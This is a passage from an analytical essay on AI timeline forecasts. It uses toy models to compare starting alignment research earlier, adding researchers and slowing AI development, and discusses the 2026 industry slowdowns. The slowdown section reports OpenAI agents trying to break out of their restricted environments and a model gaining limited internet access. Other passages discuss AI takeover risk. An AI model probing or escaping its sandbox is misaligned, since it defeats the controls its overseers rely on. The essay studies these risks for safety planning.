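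The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland was very uncertain, giving a 10 percent chance of arrival by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of a date after October 2070.

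These August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that some of its forecasters had previously made this assumption while its published materials implied the opposite. The dates therefore exclude any delay that governments or companies might impose, which makes them suitable for calculating what such a delay would be worth.

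The group changed its view again after METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, investigated the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. They meant, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over the world's best team of human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

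*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction), reported much later dates. It asked when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

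The expert median of 2050 leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel will not agree by 2100. If we include that chance and interpolate linearly between the published figures, the probability of agreement does not pass 50 percent until about 2057.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date or chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
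| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April and May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Expert median of 2050 | It happens before 2100 |

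These forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. The panel's definition requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI could probably take control of important computer systems while still being too expensive to replace accountants, so the deadline might come well before AGI as the panel defines it. One of the main questions about general AI on the forecasting website Metaculus also requires a system to assemble a complicated model car, so the answer depends partly on robotics.

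Definitions can't explain all of the gap, because the AI that Lifland and colleagues think might automate all white-collar work before 2028 would nearly meet the panel's requirements. The panel, which made its forecasts before METR's investigation, may have been too cautious. Its members expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a human three to four hours. METR measured a model at just over three hours in May, before the survey closed.

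The November forecasts rely heavily on one uncertain estimate. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reported that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. A speedup of 1.1 times would be hardly any acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis might have shown whether capabilities research has serial steps that more AI researchers cannot shorten.

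Mowshowitz, who writes about AI developments, thought the change was in the right direction but too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he pointed to data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could finish 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied.

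Paul Christiano, who disputed much of Yudkowsky's argument in 2013, now expects very rapid progress very soon. According to Mowshowitz, he thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Of these forecasts, his most closely matches the deadline in the argument because it concerns takeover itself.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all of them had shortened their estimates in recent years, although none seemed especially reliable. According to Inc. Russia, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent in November 2026.

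### Putting the forecasts into the rule

If Soares's imaginary 25 years of serial work had begun when he wrote about them in 2022, researchers would finish in 2047, three years before the expert panel's median. If we treat the panel's AGI as the deadline and again draw a straight line between its figures, there is about a 35 percent chance that the deadline falls before 2047. The research therefore has about a 65 percent chance of finishing in time, and an extra year changes that chance by about 1.8 percentage points.

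The chance is much smaller under the AI Futures forecasts. In August, Halstead put the probability of an automated coder at 60 percent by January 2030, 80 percent by January 2035 and 90 percent by January 2050. If, for illustration, its arrival is the deadline, an extra year raises the chance of finishing in time by an average of about 0.7 percentage points for research that would finish between 2035 and 2050. For research that would finish during 2029, it raises the chance by about 10 points. On this forecast, extra time matters most to short projects, because long ones would probably miss the deadline anyway.

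The November forecast makes the contrast greater. A 35 to 65 percent chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028 averages roughly 2.5 to 5 percentage points a month from the forecast's publication to the end of 2027. For a safety result due during 2027, finishing a month earlier would raise the chance of beating the deadline by about as much as finishing a year earlier does in the toy example with a deadline between years 10 and 40. Work that began in 2022 and takes until 2047 would still need about 20 years at the end of 2027, so postponing the deadline by a year or two would not save it.

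However, the forecasters' record suggests that they should spread their probability more widely. In August, even the most aggressive of their models gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by as much as the group now infers from METR's report (Lifland and colleagues). Either something they thought very unlikely happened within three months or the new estimate is wrong, and both possibilities are reasons to be less sure about 2027. A wider spread would lower the value of a month in 2027 and raise the value of a year in the 2040s. Mowshowitz similarly rejected both plans that need more time than a 2027 arrival would allow and plans that fail if AI takes longer.

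## Starting earlier, adding researchers or postponing the deadline

People who want alignment research to finish in time can start it sooner, hire more researchers or try to delay capable AI. Starting sooner and delaying AI both add calendar time, while hiring adds effort. Starting sooner looks like the easiest way to gain a year, because researchers can begin without anyone's permission, whereas a delay requires rival companies to cooperate. The main objection is that people who start early may work on the wrong thing.

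### Early work and the wrong problem

The philosopher Toby Ord called this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 paper about threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then find that another risk was more serious, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth if done later.

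Other work, such as choosing a better direction, acquiring skills and recruiting people, brings benefits for longer if done sooner. Ord guessed that an hour spent on recruitment could produce a hundred hours of later work, and he thought this kind of work might be worth ten times as much early on. If both guesses are relative to later research, an early hour of recruitment is worth about a hundred early hours of specific research.

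Serial depth was his remaining reason to start early, and the one he was least sure of. He did not know how many years ahead deep research had to begin. The examples he found in the business literature covered a couple of years at most, while Soares later imagined 25 years.

That difference matters because nearsightedness only discounts early work, while missing the deadline makes late work worthless. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the deadline is in year 30. Research that starts now has a 5 percent chance of addressing the right problem, and research that starts in year 20 has a 50 percent chance. If the work takes 5 serial years, waiting makes success ten times as likely. If it takes 15, research that starts in year 20 misses the deadline, so starting now is better. Somebody who doesn't know how long the work takes should start now only if they are more than 90 percent sure that it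 takes over ten years. Yudkowsky's odds of 2:1 to 4:1 for his claim about theory and serial depth amount to 67 to 80 percent, so even he would not clearly meet that threshold, though he might well reject the tenfold discount.

The test is too strict in one respect, because a field doesn't have to assign everybody at once. The long pieces in Soares's model occupy only four people. A field that will eventually employ hundreds can put a few on each of several possible long pieces and leave the rest of the work until people understand the problem better. Most of Ord's advice to wait then still applies to most of the labour.

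Early mistakes may also be less wasteful than the discount suggests. If Soares is right that newcomers need to learn a slightly wrong set of concepts before they can replace it, somebody has to develop the wrong set first. Ord similarly allowed that early research could show whether a risk was credible or make the subject respectable among academics. But he counted these as ways of choosing a direction and growing the field, and they don't help if the field is studying the wrong risk altogether.

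Ord expected most of the risk from AI to come 25 to 35 years after he wrote, based on surveys with medians of 2040 and 2050. He thought the best career advice might change over the decades from recruitment to building flexible resources and then to specialist technical work. If the recent forecasts of 2027 to 2035 are right, it is already time for technical work. Waiting for a clearer view would now gain little, and a recruit who needs six years of training may not be ready in time.

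### Preparing for early or late arrival

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked whether safety researchers should prepare for AI that arrives within 20 years or in the 50 years after that. At the time, almost everyone thought the later period was much more likely. But if AI arrives later, many other people will have worked on its safety by then, so an extra person-year of work will make less difference.

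He called the two problems S and L. The value v of a unit of work is the probability p of facing the problem multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves it. Under his logarithmic rule for problems of unknown difficulty, that chance is proportional to n/r, where r is the total effort the problem will receive before the deadline and n measures how relevant today's work will turn out to be. So

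v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each ratio from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of early and late arrival | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of present work to each problem | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total effort each problem will receive | 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30 | 10 |
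| h(L)/h(S) | Effort each problem has already received | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10 | 3 |

The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3, so a unit of work on early arrival is worth three times as much as a unit on late arrival. This model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much other people do later. A second model goes to the opposite extreme. It assumes that effort grows exponentially from whatever has already been done, so that adding 1 percent to the total today leaves it 1 percent higher ever after. Under the logarithmic rule, that 1 percent is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. The ratio of values is then

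p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66,

which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models and leaned weakly towards more work on early arrival. The estimates are too scattered to support more than that. Combining the lowest figures in the first model gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153.

Neither model includes a minimum time for solving alignment. If alignment needed 25 serial years from 2015, preparing for AI that arrived within 20 years would have been useless, however neglected the problem was. Suppose instead that the minimum is between 5 and 50 years, that it is as likely to fall between 5 and 10 years as between 10 and 20, and so on for every doubling, and that AI is equally likely to arrive in any year of each period. Researchers who started in 2015 could finish in time in about 28 percent of the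 early cases and 90 percent of the late ones. If we treat finishing in time as a separate requirement, the first ratio falls from 3.3 to about 1, and the advantage of preparing for early arrival disappears.

Forecasts have changed a lot since 2015. If someone now thinks AI is four times as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the following five decades, and keeps the other medians, the first model gives a ratio of 60 and the second gives 12, so both now favour early arrival. But fewer than ten years remain until 2035. If the research began only now, with the same uncertainty about its minimum length, it would finish in time in about 6 percent of the early cases and 78 percent of the late ones, which brings the ratios back down to roughly 5 and 1. The other medians are also out of date, so these figures mainly show how strongly the answer depends on the length of the serial part.

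*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough note, compares how much good a given effort would do if AI research were completely automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. It sets aside how likely each date is. The value of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Two sets of estimates put the value of a future without a takeover about 30 and 50 percent higher for 2035 than for 2027, mainly because a sudden arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power. On the higher estimate, lowering the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case is worth as much as lowering it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

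Forethought concludes that experienced researchers who can start at once probably clear this bar and should prepare for the early dates. Funders should aim closer to 2035, since they can't get many new researchers trained by 2027. The estimates are fragile, because the people who made them said they might easily have reversed the ranking on a different day. The advice also assumes that the work available to experienced researchers is short enough to finish in time. A project that needs three more serial years contributes nothing in the 2027 case, however good its researchers are, so people who believe in long serial projects have a reason to prepare for later dates.

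### How fast to spend the money

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a funder who can buy research and influence over AI developers now or invest the money and buy more later. The two purchases together determine how prepared people are when AGI arrives. If P is preparedness, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−l × (P − P₀))).

This S-shaped curve starts almost flat, rises most steeply at P₀, where the chance is one half, and then flattens out again. A larger l makes the rise steeper, and in the limit the curve becomes the single step in the argument about serial time. A funder with plenty of money can spend enough to reach the steep part right away, while a poorer one may do better to save until it can afford to do the same.

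A larger budget greatly raises the chance of success in this model. With the budget Cook and Corlouer assumed, the chance was about 32 percent, after a discount for other catastrophes and for work that turns out not to matter. It was 9 percent with a tenth of that budget and 67 percent with ten times as much. In Soares's model, by contrast, multiplying a field of 40 people by ten changes nothing.

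The two results differ because of how the funder buys research. Leaving aside research that goes out of date, the stock R grows each year by

x^η × R^α,

where x is the year's spending on research. Cook and Corlouer used α to represent how serial the research is. If α is positive, each result makes further research cheaper, for example by revealing subproblems that more people can work on. If it is negative, progress increasingly depends on a few problems that only a few people can solve. They tried −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and found that the funder should spend faster in both the highly serial and the highly parallelizable case than in between. They found the serial result more surprising and left it for later work.

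The result for a negative α is weak evidence about serial research, because a negative α doesn't create a minimum completion time. When the stock is 100, a given amount of spending buys a tenth as much research with an α of −0.5 as with an α of zero. Research becomes expensive, but a funder with enough money can still buy any amount of it in any length of time. Changing α also changes the cost of research from the first day, so the serial case may just be a harder problem. Elsewhere in the model, making the problem harder raised the optimal spending rate when AGI was likely around 2030 and lowered it when AGI was likely around 2040.

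In the model, η makes rushing research expensive. It works like the economists' exponent λ, and Cook and Corlouer set it at 0.3. With α at zero, a funder who wanted ten years' research done in one year would have to spend about 2,150 times the original annual amount, or 215 times the original ten-year total.

Their advice on how much to spend is now out of date. They recommended spending at least 5 percent of the available capital a year, and up to 35 percent in some cases, when the actual rate was at most 3 percent. The capital they counted included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed a few weeks later. They also assumed that the funder couldn't change when AGI would arrive, so their model can compare early and late spending but can't estimate the value of postponing AGI.

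Cook estimated that if the funder learned six months ahead that AGI was coming and could spend a tenth of the remaining money in that time, the result would improve by 36 percent. He expected research funding to achieve very little in those months, because the work would be highly serial and only a few people inside the leading company would have the information and tools to do it. Most of the benefit would presumably come from influence, such as persuading a developer to wait.

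### Trading calendar time for progress

Soares usually objected to safety research that brings capable AI closer, even when its defenders could claim "two units of alignment progress for one unit of capabilities progress". He thought such research gave up time needed for serial work in exchange for progress on work that could be done in parallel.

The disagreement is partly about units. Research that moves both dates changes slack by

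years saved on the longest chain − years lost before the deadline.

This formula doesn't include person-years. The table below applies it to Soares's four long pieces of 25 years each, with 100 researchers and a deadline in year 26. That many researchers can finish the other work well before the long pieces are done.

| Result of the research (toy numbers) | Deadline | Alignment finished | Slack |
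|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Year 26 | Year 25 | 1 year |
| All 900 parallelizable person-years done, AI two years sooner | Year 24 | Year 25 | −1 year |
| Four years saved on three of the long pieces, AI two years sooner | Year 24 | Year 25 | −1 year |
| Four years saved on all four long pieces, AI two years sooner | Year 24 | Year 21 | 3 years |

The bottom row is also a trade of two units for one, and it is a very good trade. So the argument Soares rejected works if the units are years on the critical path. Anyone who makes that argument should be able to say which long piece of work their research shortens.

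Soares was relatively confident that many of the people who justified capabilities work at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta's research laboratory in this way were doing more harm than good. He was more supportive of some unusual theoretical research, even though it might make AI more capable, as long as researchers did not publish advances likely to bring AI much closer. He thought unusual research was less likely to shorten the time available, but might shorten it by more, because nobody else was about to have the same idea. A mainstream result usually brings progress forward by only a few months, since another group would soon have found it.

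Readers questioned the assumptions about both capabilities and alignment research. One thought that progress towards dangerous AI came almost entirely from building larger systems, so research on understanding them would barely move the deadline. Another pointed out that capabilities research may also have serial and parallelizable parts, and that speeding up the parallelizable part might not make capable AI arrive sooner. A third doubted that anyone knew which alignment work was serial. People can't protect the serial work if they can't identify it, and parallelizable research may be how they find it.

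The most important reply is that researchers need advanced models to study. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to explain why he opposed a pause in 2023 but supports slowing down now. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying alignment in them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models, he wrote, are an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong.

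Suppose he is right that the remaining work can't start until suitable models exist. If those models arrive in year 4 and the work takes three serial years, it finishes in year 7, which is a year late if dangerous AI arrives in year 6. In that case, the timing and form of a delay matter as much as its length.

| Delay (toy numbers) | Suitable models | Dangerous AI | Research finished | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
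| None | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 7 | −1 year |
| Two-year pause before year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 9 | −1 year |
| Two-year pause after year 4 | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 7 | 1 year |
| AI progress at half speed throughout | Year 8 | Year 12 | Year 11 | 1 year |

An early pause moves every date by the same amount, so it gains nothing, which supports what Amodei said about 2023. For the same reason, rushing to get suitable models sooner gains nothing unless people then slow down. But a lasting speed limit helps even if it starts before the models become useful, because it is still in force when they do. If some of the necessary research is theory that doesn't depend on advanced models, as Soares believed, even the early pause would have added two years to the time available for that theory.

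Limiting the speed of AI progress gains more time if the limit starts earlier. One commenter on proposals to limit computing power used estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that the computing power used for training grows four- or fivefold a year and that better algorithms have the same effect as a further threefold increase. If dangerous AI is five years away at that rate and governments freeze computing power, better algorithms alone would take about 12 years to produce the same progress, so the freeze gains about seven years. If dangerous AI is only one year away, the freeze gains less than a year and a half. Both figures assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate, but they might improve more slowly without new chips for experiments, or faster if AI takes over the research.

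### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, because competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September.

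In an essay published at that time, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if people used it to advance alignment. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take as long as they needed to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would check the results. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his four priorities for the extra time: better day-to-day operations, alignment, interpretability and testing. Much of this work, such as fixing monitoring systems or running more tests, seems easy to divide among people.

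The delays so far have been much shorter than a year. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them gained limited access to the internet, and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The company spent the time on security. Its AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments, and the company fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These repairs were useful, but OpenAI also paused internal use of its frontier models, so any alignment research that needed them presumably had to wait and gained no time.

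Anthropic's delay is longer and leaves its existing models available. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable" but again argued for slowing down. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. The company is also adding researchers by moving more than 100 employees from capabilities to alignment and safety.

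Anthropic has also introduced a trial rule that nobody may use a new model to research the capabilities of the next one until 14 days after training. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to stop models from producing their own successors without human involvement. If dangerous AI is four model generations away, a 14-day wait after each generation would add at most eight weeks in total, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would add at most 8 to 12 months. The real gain would be smaller, because people could continue other capabilities research during the waits.

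The value of a delay depends on how likely researchers are to miss the original deadline by no more than the length of the delay. The table shows how much each delay raises the chance of success, assuming that the research is certain to take 25 years and that every developer slows down equally.

| Delay (toy numbers) | Deadline between years 10 and 40 | Deadline between years 24 and 26 | Deadline between years 1 and 10 |
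|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.1 points | 1.5 points | 0 |
| 6 weeks | 0.4 points | 5.8 points | 0 |
| 1 year | 3.3 points | 50 points | 0 |
| 2 years | 6.7 points | 50 points | 0 |

Six weeks can therefore matter a great deal if the race is close. But if only one company delays by six weeks, the deadline may move by much less. If a rival is two weeks behind and keeps working, the deadline moves by only two weeks. Unilateral delays are more useful for encouraging rivals to delay too, which is part of Amodei's case for them. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours, but they proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans instead of a matching delay (UA.News).

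The same problem arises between countries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If Chinese companies kept up their present pace, the United States could gain only about half a year by slowing down alone. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have fewer new models to copy. It also thinks limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Finally, it considers a rule that delays only the public release of models. Such a rule might preserve the lead, but it wouldn't postpone a deadline that depends on what companies build internally.

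Amodei's confidence in an extra year or two makes most sense if the remaining serial work is short, or if the danger comes from many separate faults that people can fix one at a time. One critic of Anthropic's plans similarly guessed that the chance of an AI takeover would be around 20 percent if the company led by three months, and substantially lower if it led by two or three years and used that time well on safety. But two years would be far too few if, as Soares believes, the field may need several new generations of researchers.

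Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but rejected Amodei's view that careful operations and moderate caution can make the risks of AI very small. If Mowshowitz is right, a delay helps only if researchers spend it on something more ambitious than better operations, such as developing new theory.

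### When each choice works

Starting earlier, adding researchers and postponing the deadline solve different problems, as we can see by applying each to the same field. Suppose 50 researchers plan to start work a year from now and the deadline is in year 5. The project will take either its minimum completion time or the time 50 people need to do all the person-years of work, whichever is longer.

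| Work required (toy numbers) | Finish as planned | With 100 researchers | Starting now | With the deadline in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 person-years, minimum 2 years | Year 7 | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| 225 person-years, minimum 2 years | Year 5.5 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 200 person-years, minimum 4.5 years | Year 5.5 | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 100 person-years, minimum 3 years, needs models that arrive in year 2.5 | Year 5.5 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds if the delay comes after year 2.5 |
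| 200 person-years, minimum 20 years | Year 21 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Adding researchers is best when the minimum completion time fits comfortably before the deadline but the current researchers could not finish all the work by then. It also helps when nobody knows which line of research is critical, since more people can try more of them. New researchers take time to become useful, so hiring works better with five years left than with one.

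Starting earlier is best when the work takes a long time, the researchers know roughly what to work on and they don't have to wait for better AI models. If they are less sure what to work on, a small early group trying several approaches is safer than a large one trying a single approach. Researchers who now put off a long project until the models improve lose a year of slack for each year they wait.

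Postponing the deadline is best when the long work has already begun, or can't begin any sooner, and the likely shortfall is no longer than the delay people can achieve. It requires the leading developers to slow down together while alignment research continues at full speed. In the bottom row of the table, the deadline would have to move by 16 years. A field in that position needs either a much longer halt than Amodei has proposed or an approach to alignment with a shorter chain of steps.

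## Whether AI researchers remove the limit

Most of the calculations so far assume that people do the research. If AI systems can do it, a field might go from a thousand researchers to a million within months, and each might think many times as fast as a person. Adding researchers affects serial work very differently from making researchers faster.

### More copies or faster thinking

A company with one good AI researcher can run thousands of copies of it. Like extra people, the copies can speed up parallelizable work but can't shorten a true minimum completion time. A researcher that thinks faster spends less time on every thinking step, including those that can't be divided among researchers. But thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. To a researcher that thinks 50 times as fast as a person, a week-long training run would seem to take almost a year.

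Suppose, with invented numbers, that the longest chain of alignment work takes 25 serial years, of which researchers spend 20 thinking and 5 waiting for experiments. Ten times as many researchers still need 25 years. Researchers who think ten times as fast need 2 + 5 = 7 years. If they think s times as fast as people, the chain takes

thinking time/s + waiting time,

so it can never take less than 5 years. This is Amdahl's law again, with waiting in place of the work that nobody can divide.

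The deadline also gets closer, because the same AI can do capabilities research. Suppose capable AI was 20 years away with human researchers, half of that time spent thinking and half waiting. If AI researchers think ten times faster, the thinking takes 1 year and the waiting still takes 10, so capable AI arrives in 11 years. Alignment, which would have been five years late with human researchers, is now four years early. Other mixtures of thinking and waiting give different results.

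| Alignment: thinking + waiting (illustrative years) | Capable AI: thinking + waiting | Alignment at tenfold speed | Capable AI at tenfold speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 5 | 10 + 10 | Year 7 | Year 11 | Failure becomes success |
| 10 + 15 | 10 + 10 | Year 16 | Year 11 | Still fails |
| 20 + 5 | 18 + 2 | Year 7 | Year 3.8 | Still fails |
| 5 + 13 | 10 + 10 | Year 13.5 | Year 11 | Success becomes failure |

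At very high speeds the thinking takes almost no time, so the project with less waiting finishes first. In the top row, alignment succeeds if AI researchers think more than twice as fast as people, because at exactly twice the speed both projects take 15 years.

This changes which kinds of alignment research look hopeless. The deep theoretical work that worried Soares most requires few experiments, so fast-thinking AIs could shorten it the most, if they can do it at all.

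### Fast researchers who arrive late

The example assumes that fast AI researchers are available from the start, but in practice they will arrive partway through, perhaps not long before AI becomes dangerous. Suppose that the proportions of thinking and waiting stay constant throughout each project in the top row. At tenfold speed, each remaining year of alignment work then takes 0.28 years, and each remaining year of capabilities research takes 0.55.

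| When AI researchers arrive (illustrative) | Alignment finished | Capable AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Year 7 | Year 11 | Success |
| Year 10 | Year 14.2 | Year 15.5 | Success |
| Year 15 | Year 17.80 | Year 17.75 | Failure by about 18 days |
| Year 18 | Year 19.96 | Year 19.1 | Failure |

Alignment succeeds only if the AI researchers arrive before about year 14.8. If they arrive after about year 16.7, it fails even if they think infinitely fast, because the remaining alignment experiments take longer than the remaining capabilities experiments.

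People can improve these odds by choosing what the AI researchers work on. Suppose the researchers arrive in year 18 and work only on alignment, while people continue the capabilities research at the old pace. Capable AI then arrives in year 20, and alignment finishes about two weeks earlier. Starting slow experiments before the AI researchers arrive would also help, if people already know which experiments will be needed.

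### How much of the work is waiting

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) is a case study of an AI agent that spent several weeks on a problem in the design of AI models. About 90 percent of that time went on training models or waiting in a queue for computers. Doubling the agent's thinking speed would therefore have saved about 5 percent of the time, and even infinite speed would have saved only about 10 percent. More computers could have shortened the queue, but not necessarily the training.

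The study covers one agent and one problem, with no human researcher for comparison. If a person would have needed ten times as long to think, they would have spent slightly less than half their time waiting. Switching from human to AI researchers would then have nearly halved the length of the project, but any further increase in speed would have saved little more time.

A thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025) shows how far intuitions about this differ. It compares AI companies that have the same total computing power but very different amounts of research labour. One has 800 researchers for one week. Another has 200,000 automated researchers who are as good as the best people in the field and do 50 years of thinking in one year. Readers who expect the first company to achieve far less than a normal one are meant to conclude that the automated company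 would achieve far more than a normal one.

A commenter pointed out that the first company couldn't complete an ordinary training run, which takes longer than a week. Another proposed a fairer version, in which the 800 researchers meet for four hours a year over 50 years while their computers run the whole time. They do about as much thinking and use the same total computing, but their experiments can follow one another for decades. The commenter expected this company to get much more done than the one with a single week. The reply was that readers should ignore any advantage in serial computing. Ignoring it makes the comparison a cleaner test of what extra thinking is worth, but also leaves out the waiting that could limit fast AI researchers.

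Extra chips can't always remove the waiting either. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some computations, such as certain simulations of physical systems, consist of steps that each need the previous step's result. Training runs are also partly sequential in this way.

Capabilities research may involve a lot of waiting for experiments. A review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past improvements in AI algorithms needed large amounts of computing power to develop and test, so researchers couldn't simply find them in small models and scale them up. Readers of the thought experiment disagreed about whether AI researchers could avoid this limit by aiming for a smaller model, on which they could run many more experiments. If they can't, the deadline moves less than their thinking speed suggests. But alignment research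 gains an advantage only if its own experiments are quicker, and some researchers think those also require the most advanced models.

Better judgment can reduce the waiting by making some experiments unnecessary. Suppose the 5 years of waiting consist of ten six-month experiments. A researcher who chooses well and needs only five of them waits 2.5 years, a reduction that extra speed could not achieve. AI researchers call this skill at choosing experiments "research taste".

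*TasteVal* (2026) compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts. In recent models, its measure of taste has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. When that rate is entered into a model by the AI Futures Project, better taste alone makes progress faster and faster in 88 percent of simulations, up from 51 percent. *TasteVal* calls these results naive extrapolations. Its tasks use a single chip and give quick, reliable scores, so they are a poor guide to taste in research where results are slow or hard to interpret.

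### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, has examined how many AI researchers a project could use. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) takes the more common approach, which mainly considers whether growth in AI research labour can overcome diminishing returns. Such models, like the λ model, have no minimum completion time, so in them enough researchers could achieve anything in ten minutes. Trammell finds this implausible. Today's engineers couldn't double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, however many joined, because they would have to find, install and test several rounds of improvements.

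In his model,

effective research = the smaller of research inputs and parallelization technology.

Research inputs include researchers and computing power. "Parallelization technology" is whatever lets people or AI systems divide the work, do it at the same time and combine the results. It includes simulators that test many changes at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If a laboratory has 1,000 researchers but can coordinate only 400, hiring more won't increase its output, but better coordination could more than double it.

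Soares's toy model is a special case of this. His formula, max(25, 1,000/N) years, equals 1,000 person-years divided by the smaller of N and 40. He keeps the ceiling fixed at 40 researchers, whereas Trammell expects better tools to raise it. If the ceiling starts at 40 and doubles every five years, and there are always enough researchers to reach it, the 1,000 person-years take about 11 years instead of 25. This assumes the new tools can divide the four long pieces, which Soares would probably doubt.

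Trammell distinguishes three cases, depending on how fast this technology improves once AI has automated research.

| Growth of parallelization technology | Effect of automating research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs | Progress explodes, as in the usual models |
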